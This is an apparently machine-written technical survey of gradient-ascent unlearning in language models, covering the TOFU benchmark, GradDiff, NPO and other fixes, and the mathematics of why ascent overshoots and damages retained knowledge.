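# Excessive Unlearning by Gradient Ascent in Language Models and the Assessment of Real-World Utility

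## Unlearning in language models and the use of gradient ascent

Machine unlearning means altering a trained machine-learning model so that a chosen part of its training data no longer influences its behaviour. For large language models, the simplest approach is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Gradient ascent needs little computation and is easy to code, but it also tends to badly damage many abilities the developer wanted to keep. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) called this excessive unlearning in *Unlearning with Control*, and argued that a method's forgetting should be scored only after the model's other abilities have been restored to near their original level.

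### Probabilities and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, give a small example: the pieces "quick", "fast", "er" and "est" are enough to build six English words. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of these steps:

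$$p(y\mid x;\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{|y|}p(y^{i}\mid x,y^{<i};\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, $y^i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, and $y^{<i}$ is the answer tokens before it. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, $\ell(y\mid x;\theta)=-\log p(y\mid x;\theta)$. An answer with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Training repeatedly computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction. Some papers sum the loss over the tokens of an answer and others average it, so loss figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

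### Why remove text, and what removal means

Privacy was the first motive for unlearning in language models. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, cite the chatbot Iruda, which drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it output the home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. European data protection law also gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", which they may exercise long after a model has trained on their data. Copyright is a narrower concern. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that the law protects the wording of a work and not its facts, so a model that answers questions about a novel does not necessarily infringe unless it reproduces passages. A private fact, by contrast, is harmful in any wording. Developers also want to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons.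 Cao and Yang coined the word "unlearning" in 2015 for deleting data and its lineage. It now covers all of these aims, and Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, think this usage is too broad.

Whatever the motive, the developer has two goals. Knowledge tied to the forget set, the examples to unlearn, should deteriorate markedly, while knowledge from all other training data should stay as it was. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) call these goals removal and retention in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, the revised and retitled version of their paper.

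One procedure achieves both by construction: discard the model and train a new one from scratch without the forget set. Most formal definitions of correct unlearning start from this retrained model. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, state the strict version as

$$A(D_r)\overset{d}{=}R_A(D,A(D),D_f)$$

where $A$ is the training algorithm, $D$ the full data, $D_f$ the forget set, $D_r$ everything else, and $R_A$ the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model $A(D)$. The sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". Training involves chance (in the starting parameters and the order of examples), so the definition compares the range of models that retraining could produce with the range that unlearning could produce. If the two match, nobody who holds the unlearned model can tell that it ever contained the data. Looser definitions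 let the two distributions differ by a small margin.

Triantafillou and colleagues stress that a model retrained without the forget set can often still answer some of the questions in it by generalizing from similar examples, and that the unlearned model should then answer them too. Correct unlearning in this sense removes only the additional knowledge gained from training on the forget set.

Retraining a language model takes a great deal of computation. Jang and colleagues estimate that their method takes about 3.5 million times less. An older workaround splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so that deleting data requires retraining only the sub-models that used it. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider this approach rarely practical for modern language models, since it needs a special training pipeline from the start and far more storage.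 The remaining option is to use approximate methods, which edit the trained model.

### Three objectives

Write $L(D;\theta)$ for the average loss over a set of examples $D$. Gradient ascent (GA) maximizes the forget loss by repeating the step

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(D_f;\theta)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus. Nothing in the formula refers to any data outside the forget set, so nothing in it protects the rest of the model's knowledge.

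Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds that protection by training normally on retained examples at the same time:

$$\min_\theta\; -L(D_f;\theta)+\lambda\,L(D_r;\theta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forgetting term. In practice, $D_r$ here is only the retain set, the portion of the retained data that the method may train on. Several papers abbreviate GradDiff as GD, which readers can easily mistake for gradient descent.

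The KL-regularized variant replaces the retain loss with a comparison against the original model, whose parameters are $\theta_o$:

$$\min_\theta\; -L(D_f;\theta)+\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{s\in D_r}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=2}^{|s|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s^{<i};\theta_o)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid s^{<i};\theta)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. At every position in a retained text, the KL term penalizes the new model for assigning different probabilities to the possible next tokens than the original model did. It therefore constrains the probabilities of all tokens, whereas GradDiff rewards only a high probability for the correct one.

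### From a stopping rule to a benchmark

Jang and colleagues introduced gradient ascent as an unlearning method for language models in 2022. They tried to erase 200-token passages that were fairly easy to extract from GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. They ran gradient ascent until the target passages scored lower on two measures of memorization than the model's average for 10,000 passages from outside its training data. When they erased 32 passages from the largest model, the share of tokens in those passages that it predicted correctly fell from 93.4 to 31.0 per cent, while its average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks fell only from 52.3 to 51.9. The smallest model was damaged more, with its score on dialogue tasks falling from 9.4 to 2.6. Erasing 128 passages at once did substantial damage at every model size, but erasing them in four successive batches of 32 avoided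 nearly all of it.

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, dropped the stopping rule because they wanted the output to move as far as possible from the unwanted text, even if it became nonsense. They stated that they were not trying to match a retrained model. Their goal was to stop models from giving harmful answers, reproducing copyrighted text and stating falsehoods, and they assumed that the developer has examples of bad outputs but none of good ones. Their update combines gradient ascent on the bad answers, training towards random unrelated answers to the same prompts, and a KL term on ordinary prompts.

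Yao and colleagues tested plain gradient ascent on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. After about 200 batches, the forget loss had passed 60, yet the model still produced harmful answers. After about 1,000, it answered the sampled harmful prompts with only whitespace. They therefore recommended continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss rises sharply. A blank reply may well be good enough for an operator who must keep certain text from ever appearing. But after the same 1,000 batches, the model also answered harmless factual questions with nonsense, and they added the KL term to prevent this.

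*TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., January 2024) used gradient ascent, GradDiff and the KL variant as baselines on a common test. Each ran for five passes through the forget set, and again the stopping point did not depend on how much the model had forgotten. Utility dropped in every case, and models began to output gibberish after as few as two passes, even when the method also trained on retained data.

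Plain gradient ascent is now treated as a cautionary baseline. Lizzo and Heck call such methods "notoriously unstable at scale" and present GradDiff, KL terms and NPO as attempts to stabilize them. NPO is a loss whose gradient shrinks as the target answer becomes unlikely. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) excludes plain gradient ascent from a comparison of fourteen methods as a degenerate case, after a run in which the model's utility score fell to 0.000. GradDiff and related methods still include the ascent term.

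### How TOFU works

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) uses invented facts to give full control over where a model learned them. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, 4,000 in all. A first trial with a loose prompt produced 50 authors with similar lives: most were born in the 1970s, and their book titles were full of the words "tides" and "shadows". For the final version, Maini and colleagues fixed each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and drew words for the book titles from a catalogue of real books.

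One question in the benchmark is which genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in, and the correct answer is historical fiction. The benchmark also includes a paraphrase of that answer and false answers built on the same template, such as one that gives her genre as romance. Testers can use these to check whether the model still favors the correct answer when the wording changes.

The experiment then has three steps.

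1. Fine-tune an existing model on all 200 authors, computing the loss on the answers only. Llama-2-7B went from 0.36 to 0.98 on a score of overlap with the correct answers, so it did learn them.
2. Apply an unlearning method to 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent. The computation may grow only in proportion to the forget set, so a method can use about one retained example for each forgotten one.
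3. Test the result on the forgotten authors, the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts.

The last three sets are increasingly distant from the forgotten material, and Maini and colleagues combine the scores on them into a single number, model utility. To measure forgetting, they statistically compare the unlearned model with one fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. This second model serves as the retrained model, and it is practical to produce because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated.

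*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. It is an easy testbed because the tester knows exactly which examples to remove and which to keep, each fact has a single source, and the people concerned are obscure. Someone handling a real deletion request would first have to find the relevant text. Wang and colleagues made the test a little harder by holding out 400 retained pairs that the unlearning method never trains on. These pairs show whether knowledge survives when the method does not reinforce it.

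### Three senses of "excessive"

Wang and colleagues define excessive unlearning as a rise in the forget loss far beyond what removal needs. When they ran GradDiff on Phi-1.5, a small language model, with the 10 per cent TOFU split, the loss rose from about 0.08 to about 88.8. If the loss is read as the negative log-probability of an answer, the answer's probability fell from roughly 92 per cent to about one in $10^{38}$. The definition depends on how large a rise removal needs, which Wang and colleagues do not specify. The stopping rule of Jang and colleagues was one way to set that limit. *H2DF* (2026) proposes a similar one, in which the loss on the forgotten text is brought to the level of comparable text that the model never trained on.

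"Excessive" can also mean visible harm, either to knowledge that should survive or to the quality of the output. In the same run, after 20 steps, the model answered a question about Kalkidan Abera's latest book with a fluent sentence and the wrong title, which is roughly the desired result. By step 250, it repeated the word "Kuwait" over and over. Its reply to a question about an author it was supposed to remember broke off in the middle of her name.

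The remaining sense is departure from the retrained model. *FaLW* (2026) uses "over-forgetting" in this way to describe SalUn, an unlearning method that gives the forget set consistently lower probabilities than retraining would. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) points out that comparison with the original model shows how much has changed, but only comparison with retrained models shows whether the change is the right one. Overshooting can also defeat the purpose of deletion. Liu and colleagues, whom the TOFU paper credits with GradDiff, warned that a model that does as badly as possible on the removed data reveals that the data was removed. GradDiff is nonetheless designed to go past the retrained model. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) put the weight on the forget term instead. When that weight is zero, the model trains only on the retained data, so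 the objective is the same as in retraining, and any positive weight moves the objective away from that.

The three senses often occur together in gradient ascent, but they don't have to. Zhao and colleagues tuned several methods on a small network for handwritten digits until each had the same forget loss as the retrained model. None had overshot by the loss criterion, yet their outputs differed widely from one another and from the retrained model's. This shows that models can match on loss and still differ in their outputs, but it doesn't show how large the difference is in a language model. SalUn trains on retained data to protect the model's abilities and still pushes performance on the forget set too low, so protecting retained knowledge does not guarantee that a model will match the retrained one.

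A model retrained without the forget set may be the wrong standard for unlearning hazardous knowledge. If the forget set holds a few sample texts on making a weapon, the retrained model can still pick up the same knowledge from other documents, so a model that matched it would forget too little. Triantafillou and colleagues propose reserving the word "unlearning" for removing the knowledge as a whole and calling the deletion of particular examples "untraining".

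Excessive unlearning is judged by the forget loss in the next section, on why gradient ascent does not stop by itself. It is judged by harm to retained knowledge and to output in the sections on how forgetting spreads, what gradient ascent did to the models it was tested on, comparing methods at equal retained performance, and real-world utility. In the section on detecting excess forgetting, it is judged by departure from the retrained model.

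## Why gradient ascent does not stop by itself

Ordinary training slows down as it succeeds. Once a model gives the right token a probability near 1, the gradient is almost zero and further steps change little. Gradient ascent follows the same gradient in the opposite direction. It pushes the probability toward 0, where the gradient is largest, so the forget loss has no natural stopping point.

### The push on a single token

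A language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If $y$ is the correct token, the loss is $\ell=-\log p_y=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-z_y$. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p_y),\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad (k\neq y)$$

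Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the correct token's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$. Ascent lowers that logit in the same proportion. The quantity $1-p_y$ is the push on the token, and it depends on the probability like this:

| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| about 3 in $10^{39}$ | 88.8 | 1.00 |

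Training climbs this table and loses force on the way up. Ascent descends it and gains force until the push levels off near 1.

The top and bottom rows are the start and end of Wang and colleagues' GradDiff run on Phi-1.5, if the reported losses are per token. By the end, the model has no realistic chance of producing the correct token, yet each step still lowers that token's logit about as hard as it did at a probability of 1 per cent. The per-token reading is an assumption, because Wang and colleagues define the loss over the whole answer. If the losses are instead totals for a 40-token answer, the average loss per token rises from 0.002 to 2.2. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.11 and a push of about 0.89, which is still more than 400 times the push at the start.

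The same formula predicts a slow start. A well-learned token at 0.92 gets only 8 per cent of the force it will get later, so ascent speeds up as it works. (Wang and colleagues put the flat beginning of their loss curve down to a gradual warm-up of the step size, which would have the same effect.)

Gradient ascent raises each wrong token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most probable wrong token gains the most and its lead grows. In the limit, a single wrong token $j$ holds nearly all the probability. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient is then $+1$ on $j$, $-1$ on $y$ and zero elsewhere. Its length is $\sqrt2$, so it never approaches zero. This concentration on one token may partly explain why damaged models repeat one word over and over, but a calculation for one position in a text cannot establish that.

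### Is the retain loss too small to matter?

GradDiff adds ordinary training on retained examples, which should preserve the model's other behavior. Wang and colleagues attribute its failure mainly to the retain loss being much smaller than the forget loss, which gives it less influence on the parameter updates.

Updates depend on the gradient of the loss rather than its value, so adding a constant 1,000 to the forget loss would not change any update. When the forget loss grows nineteenfold, from 4.6 to 88.8, the magnitude of its gradient with respect to the token's logit rises only from 0.99 to 1.

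The imbalance is much smaller when measured by the push on each logit. A retained token at a probability of 0.92 pushes its logit up with a force of 0.08, while a suppressed forget token pushes its logit down with a force of 1. That ratio is about 13 to 1, whereas the two losses differ by more than 1,000 to 1. If unlearning lowers the retained token's probability to 0.1, its push rises to 0.9 and nearly matches the one on the forget side. The retain term therefore resists weakly at first and strongly once the damage is done. The run on Phi-1.5 fits this account. The retain loss jumped at around step 60, just as the forget loss began to rise sharply, and then quickly came back down, which could not have happened if the updates had ignored the retain term.

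This also limits where GradDiff can settle. At a resting point, the gradients of the two terms must cancel:

$$\lambda\,\nabla_\theta L(D_r;\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(D_f;\theta)$$

If the forget gradient on the right is not zero, the retain gradient on the left cannot be zero either. The two can therefore balance only when the model fits the retained examples less well than it could, since the retain gradient is zero at the best fit. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this loss of fit but does not remove it.

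Wang and colleagues mention two further causes, both of which still apply when the analysis uses gradients instead of losses. The method may train on too few of the retained examples, and the gradients of the two terms may conflict. The first matters a great deal, since only the retained examples used in training can counteract the ascent. In the same run, the retain loss recovered on those examples, but performance on held-out retained data stayed far below its original level.

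### Growing weights and the missing resting point

The gradients on the logits can't exceed a fixed size, but the gradients on the model's weights have no such limit. Garg and colleagues explain how the weight gradients grow in a feedforward network, where each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a simple function.

They start from the lead $m$ of the strongest wrong token's logit over the correct token's. With $C$ tokens in the vocabulary, the loss lies between two bounds:

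$$m\le \ell\le \log(1+Ce^{m})$$

For the loss on a token to go to infinity, the largest logit must exceed that token's logit by an amount that also goes to infinity, so the logits themselves must grow without bound. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a loss of 88.8 on one token means that another token's logit is higher by at least about 78.

The last layer computes the logits by multiplying its weights $W$ by the previous layer's outputs, the activations $a$, so the size of the logits is at most the size of $W$ times the size of $a$. If the logits grow without limit while the activations stay bounded, the weights must also grow without limit. If the activations are unbounded, the gradient on the last layer's weights becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, since it is the product of the logit gradient and the activations. A further theorem extends the problem to earlier layers. The error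 signal passes back through $W$ to reach them, so a growing $W$ magnifies it.

The theorems assume, but do not prove, that the loss goes to infinity. They cover only pure ascent, without a retain term, in a network without attention layers. The theorem about earlier layers also assumes bounded activations, a logit gradient that stays partly aligned with the direction $W$ amplifies most, and intermediate layers that pass the signal back without losing any direction. Garg and colleagues express this last condition as a factor that is above zero at every step. Their conclusion requires a stronger condition, because a factor that stayed positive but shrank towards zero could cancel the growth in $W$.

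Experiments nevertheless suggest that the runaway growth occurs in an actual language model, even with a retain term. Garg and colleagues ran GradDiff on Phi-1.5 with the 10 per cent TOFU split, training only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the frozen original weights. Over 1,000 steps, the gradient norm in the feedforward layers reached about $10^5$, while weights and gradients in the attention layers grew far less. The theory offers a plausible reason for the growth.

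*Crossing the Margin Cliff* analyzes the same problem through stationary points, the parameter settings where the gradient is zero and training would stop. It measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, and is positive when the correct token is the model's first choice. Plain ascent keeps lowering the correct token's probability even after suppressing it, and has no retain term to counteract this, so the margin falls towards minus infinity. Under plain ascent, utility on TOFU collapsed within tens of steps.

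GradDiff behaved differently on the smaller models in the paper's main comparison. On Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the forget margin settled above the retrained model's. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the margin went slightly below the retrained model's, by about 0.5, but general utility collapsed. A retain term can therefore make the margin settle, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will still be useful.

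### NPO's fading push

If the trouble is a push that never fades, an obvious remedy is to make it fade. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, did this by adapting a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They treated every answer in the forget set as a rejected answer with no preferred partner. The resulting loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

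where $p$ is the answer's current probability, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive setting. The gradient is the one from plain ascent, multiplied for each example by a weight:

$$w=\frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start $p$ equals $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the weight is 1 and NPO is identical to gradient ascent. With $\beta=0.5$, the weight falls to about 0.18 when the answer is a hundred times less likely than at the start, and to about 0.02 when it is ten thousand times less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the corresponding weights are 0.77 and 0.57, so NPO slows the ascent much less. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes that of plain ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

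They also prove that, for logistic regression, a simple two-outcome classifier, the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes that the model has at least as many parameters as there are forget examples and that the inputs barely overlap. Because a logarithm has no upper limit, NPO slows the drift even in this setting but does not stop it.

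Gradient ascent and NPO differed greatly on TOFU with Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues measured forget quality as the p-value from TOFU's comparison of the unlearned model with the retrained one, and counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. On the 1 per cent split, ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the right step would have helped, but that step varied from case to case with no discernible pattern. NPO's forget quality reached a plateau and stayed there. On the 10 per cent split, NPO with a retain term was the only method to exceed 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. With a retain weight of 12, it exceeded 0.05 even when the forget set was 90 per cent of the data.

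The retain term improved forgetting as well as utility. Forget quality rose as Zhang and colleagues increased the term's weight from 0 to 2 on the 10 per cent split. They conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence templates while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers like those of a retrained model. Forget quality fell when the weight was increased further, from 2 to 5.

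The optimizer may be another reason why NPO benefits from a retain term. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW, which they used throughout, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. If NPO is the only term in the objective and the weights on all examples shrink together, AdamW can enlarge the steps again and partly offset the shrinkage. With a retain term, the shrinking weights also change the balance between the two terms, which AdamW's rescaling cannot undo.

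Later results for NPO are less favorable. Garg and colleagues reproduce figures from earlier papers for Phi-1.5 on the 10 per cent split, in which NPO lowers utility from 0.52 to 0.37 and has a forget quality of about 0.00003. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested unlearning of hazardous biological knowledge. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, the model unlearned with NPO produced abnormal repeated tokens. They also found that models unlearned with the group of methods derived from ascent, which includes NPO, answered few general-knowledge questions correctly. These results are consistent with NPO's formula. The weight starts at 1, so NPO's early steps are those of ascent. Because the weight depends only on the forget answer's probability, damage to anything else does not reduce it.

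### How fading can leave forgetting incomplete

NPO's weight can also shrink too soon, because it depends on the probability of the whole answer, which is a product over tokens. If an answer has 20 tokens and the probability of each falls from 0.92 to 0.58, the whole answer becomes about ten thousand times less likely, and with $\beta=0.5$ the weight drops to 0.02. Yet every correct token still has more than half the probability at its position, so a model that always outputs its most likely token would reproduce the answer word for word. Real unlearning won't spread the drop so evenly, but the example shows that a tiny weight does not prove that the answer is gone.

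*Crossing the Margin Cliff* provides evidence of a related effect. It tests fourteen unlearning methods on Llama-3 models of three sizes, measuring the margin at the position in each answer where the model is most uncertain. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the forget margin ended above the retrained model's, meaning that the unlearned model still favored the forgotten answers more than a model that never learned them. The exception was GradDiff on the largest model, where utility collapsed.

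As a result, the answers are easy to bring back. Fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter model on just 20 examples from the forget set restored much of the rest. Its outputs for the remaining forget examples then had an average ROUGE-L overlap of 0.41 with the original answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models tended to recover more when the unlearning method had stopped further above the retrained model's margin, with rank correlations of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 for the three model sizes.

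According to the paper, training on retained text also reinforces the forgotten answers, because retained and forgotten questions share much of their wording. On TOFU, the retained text contains about 44 per cent of the word pairs in the forget set. A fading loss eventually becomes too weak to overcome this reinforcement. Once the two effects balance, training for more epochs with the same objective does not change the margin.

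This account fits ten of the fourteen methods, those whose push on a token fades as the token becomes unlikely. The push does not fade in GradDiff and three others, yet they also mostly stopped above the retrained model. For those four, the theorem assumes that something keeps the correct token's odds up. Fading is therefore one cause of incomplete forgetting, but probably not the only one. The evidence that forgetting is incomplete is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. In 34 of the 42 combinations, the measured odds of the correct tokens were enough to show, without that assumption, that the margin was above the retrained model's.

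The remedy in the same paper, Margin Calibration, is a short extra round of training. Its push depends on how far a token's margin $m$ still lies above the retrained model's margin $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at the same position:

$$\text{push on the margin}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(m-m_{\mathrm{ref}})}}$$

with $\kappa=5$. An unlikely token still gets nearly the full push if its margin is too high, and the push fades only below the target. A KL term on unrelated instructions limits the side effects. On the 1-billion-parameter model, this cut the average overlap after the 20-example attack from 0.41 to 0.18.

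Average utility on TOFU fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when the same evaluation code scored both versions. The forget margin ended up on average 30.8 below that of the retrained model, which was the target. This is a factor of about $10^{13}$ in relative probability, so the unlearning was excessive by that standard. General knowledge held up better on the larger models, where scores on the MMLU exam benchmark stayed within 0.03 of their earlier level for eleven of the fourteen methods. The main version needs a retrained model to supply the target margins. A variant that takes them from the original model resisted the attack almost as well, but its utility fell to 0.07.

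### Changing the direction, the weights or the route

Other proposals restrain ascent without changing the fading. The simplest are capping the forget loss, stopping early, and averaging the unlearned model's parameters with those of the original. The section on comparing methods at equal retained performance covers these three.

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) changes the direction of the update. The method combines each forget example with $K-1$ harmless ones, such as similar questions from the retain set or the reply "I don't know". The forget example gets the weight $-\left(1-\frac{K-1}{K}r\right)$ and each harmless example gets $-\frac{r}{K}$, where a negative weight means ascent and a positive one means ordinary training. Setting $r=0$ gives plain ascent. With $K=5$ and $r=-4$, the forget example has a weight of $-4.2$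 and each of the four harmless ones has a weight of $+0.8$. The ascent on the forget example is therefore stronger than in plain ascent and does not fade, but the method may help because part of every update now moves the model towards sensible text.

The gains depended on the model. On the 1 per cent TOFU split, forget quality for OPT-2.7B rose from 0.054 with plain ascent to 0.405 with $r=-4$, and for Phi-1.5 from 0.054 to 0.097 at several negative values of $r$. For Llama-2-7B, no setting beat plain ascent's 0.0068, and some did worse. The better forgetting on OPT-2.7B came with a drop in overlap on retained answers from 0.644 to 0.589. The best $r$ differs between models and shifts during training, so users have to search for it. Plain ascent lowered utility on Llama-2-7B only from 0.624 to 0.599, so the test gives little evidence about whether smoothing would prevent a collapse.

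Garg and colleagues bound the weights instead. An ordinary low-rank adapter adds the product $AB^{T}$ of two small matrices to the original weights $W_0$. They pass that product through a sine function:

$$W=W_0+\sin(\omega AB^{T})$$

with $\omega=100$. However long ascent runs, no entry of the added matrix can leave the range from $-1$ to $1$. They apply this only to the feedforward layers, where they saw the growth, and only to adapters, because squeezing the original weights through a sine would destroy what the model had learned.

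On Phi-1.5 with the 10 per cent split, GradDiff with ordinary adapters had a forget quality of about $10^{-15}$ and a utility of 0.28. With the sine, forget quality was 0.94 and utility was 0.52, the same as before unlearning. The gradient norm stayed between 10 and 100. The bound alone can't fully explain this, because a matrix with millions of entries can still change a model drastically even if each entry moves by at most 1. The choice of function also mattered, since tanh, which has the same bounds, reached a forget quality of only 0.34.

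The method preserved knowledge less well on MUSE, a benchmark that includes unlearning news articles. The score for retained knowledge fell from 55.2 to 42.1, below the 50.9 of GradDiff with ordinary adapters. However, the sine cut verbatim recall of the forget set to 0.8, while ordinary adapters left it at 84.7. Results for Llama-3.1-70B are uncertain because forget quality is 0.85 to 0.92 in the paper's text but 0.42 to 0.48 in its table.

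Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, do without ascent altogether. They first train the model to memorize the forget set even better, while a KL term keeps its predictions on the retain set unchanged. Then they step from the original parameters $\theta_o$ in the direction opposite to that training:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{forget}}=\theta_o+\alpha(\theta_o-\theta_{\mathrm{mem}})$$

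Here $\theta_{\mathrm{mem}}$ is the model that has memorized the forget set, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of forgetting. All the training is ordinary gradient descent, so the gradient shrinks as the probabilities approach 1, and training converges. The developer chooses $\alpha$ afterwards and can try other values without further training.

This relies on the model responding roughly linearly to small parameter changes, so that reversing a change reverses its effect. Huang and colleagues prove, under standard smoothness assumptions, that the memorizing stage converges without collapse. The proof does not cover the extrapolated model, which training never produces. Their experiments show where the approximation begins to fail. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, forget quality rose from 0.015 at $\alpha=0.5$ to 0.063 at $\alpha=4$, then dropped to 0.032 at $\alpha=8$. Over the same range, overlap with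 the correct answers on retained data fell from 0.98 to 0.90.

At $\alpha=4$ the method beat plain ascent on both goals, with a forget quality of 0.063 against 0.014 and a utility of 0.650 against 0.633. The advantage is modest, and plain ascent had hardly damaged the model in this comparison either, since the original model's utility was 0.635.

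## How forgetting spreads to data that should be kept

A language model produces every answer from the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer less likely also changes the probability of others. The effect on a retained example depends largely on how closely its context and the words of its answer resemble those of the forgotten examples.

### What one ascent step does to another example

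Take a single ascent step of size $\eta$ on a forget example $f$. To a first approximation, the loss on a retained example $q$ changes by

$$\Delta \ell_q\approx \eta\,\nabla\ell_q\cdot\nabla\ell_f$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the loss on $q$ rises. If they are at right angles, the loss on $q$ stays the same, and if they point in opposite directions, it falls.

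For the weights of the last layer, the dot product splits into two factors. Let $a$ be the activations that enter this layer at one position in the text, $p$ the vector of probabilities for the next token, and $u$ a vector with a 1 at the correct token and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\nabla\ell_q\cdot\nabla\ell_f=(a_q\cdot a_f)\,\big[(p_q-u_q)\cdot(p_f-u_f)\big]$$

The factor $a_q\cdot a_f$ measures how similarly the model represents the two contexts, and the factor in square brackets compares the prediction errors. If the contexts are similar and have the same correct next token, the bracket is positive, so ascent damages the retained prediction. When both correct tokens have a probability of 0.9, the bracket is at least 0.01. Once ascent has lowered the forget token's probability to 0.1, with the retained token's still at 0.9, the bracket is at least 0.09, so the harm per step grows as forgetting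 proceeds. If the correct tokens differ, the bracket can be slightly negative, and the retained prediction may improve at first.

Unlearning therefore puts the model's predictions of words like "the" and "was" at risk, because they are the correct next word in many retained sentences. The same is true of a place name that is also the answer to other questions. Earlier layers also contribute to the dot product, but their contributions can't be described as simply.

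### Near neighbors lose the most

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work out the cumulative effect of many steps for linear regression with one deleted example $x_f$. Each ascent step multiplies the model's error on that example by $1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$. If this factor is 1.1, the error is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The prediction for a retained example $x_q$ shifts by a fixed share of the shift on the deleted one, namely $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle/\lVert x_f\rVert^2$. Compared with retraining, its expected squared error is higher by

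$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\,c\,\sigma^2+O_p(1/n)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, $n$ is the number of examples, and $c$ depends on the steps and the deleted example but not on $x_q$. Halving the overlap reduces the harm to a quarter. The exponential growth is specific to squared error, because in a language model the gradient on a logit levels off near 1.

Their experiments on image classifiers show the same dependence on similarity. After they deleted the digit 9 from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the classes that the network represented as closest to 9 lost the most accuracy compared with a network retrained without the 9s. In a harder test, they deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five runs.

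| Pictures | Retrained model | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| All retained training pictures | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| All test pictures | 72.1 | 69.6 |
| Deleted couches | 47.4 | 68.6 |
| Retained couches | 99.7 | 66.6 |
| Couches in the test set | 49.6 | 31.0 |

The overall averages look fine, but the model no longer recognizes a third of the retained couches. Gradient ascent degraded the class as a whole, leaving the deleted and retained couches at almost the same accuracy. Compared with the retrained model, it forgot too little of the deleted half and far too much of the retained half.

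Further training on the retained data may not fully repair this. Dolgova and Stich analyze a related method, which trains the model on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. In logistic regression with at least as many parameters as examples, using the full retain set and vanishing regularization, the model ends up agreeing with the retrained one on every retained training example, but not necessarily on new examples. Any part of a new example that lies along the deleted examples, and that the retained ones do not account for, still produces an error.

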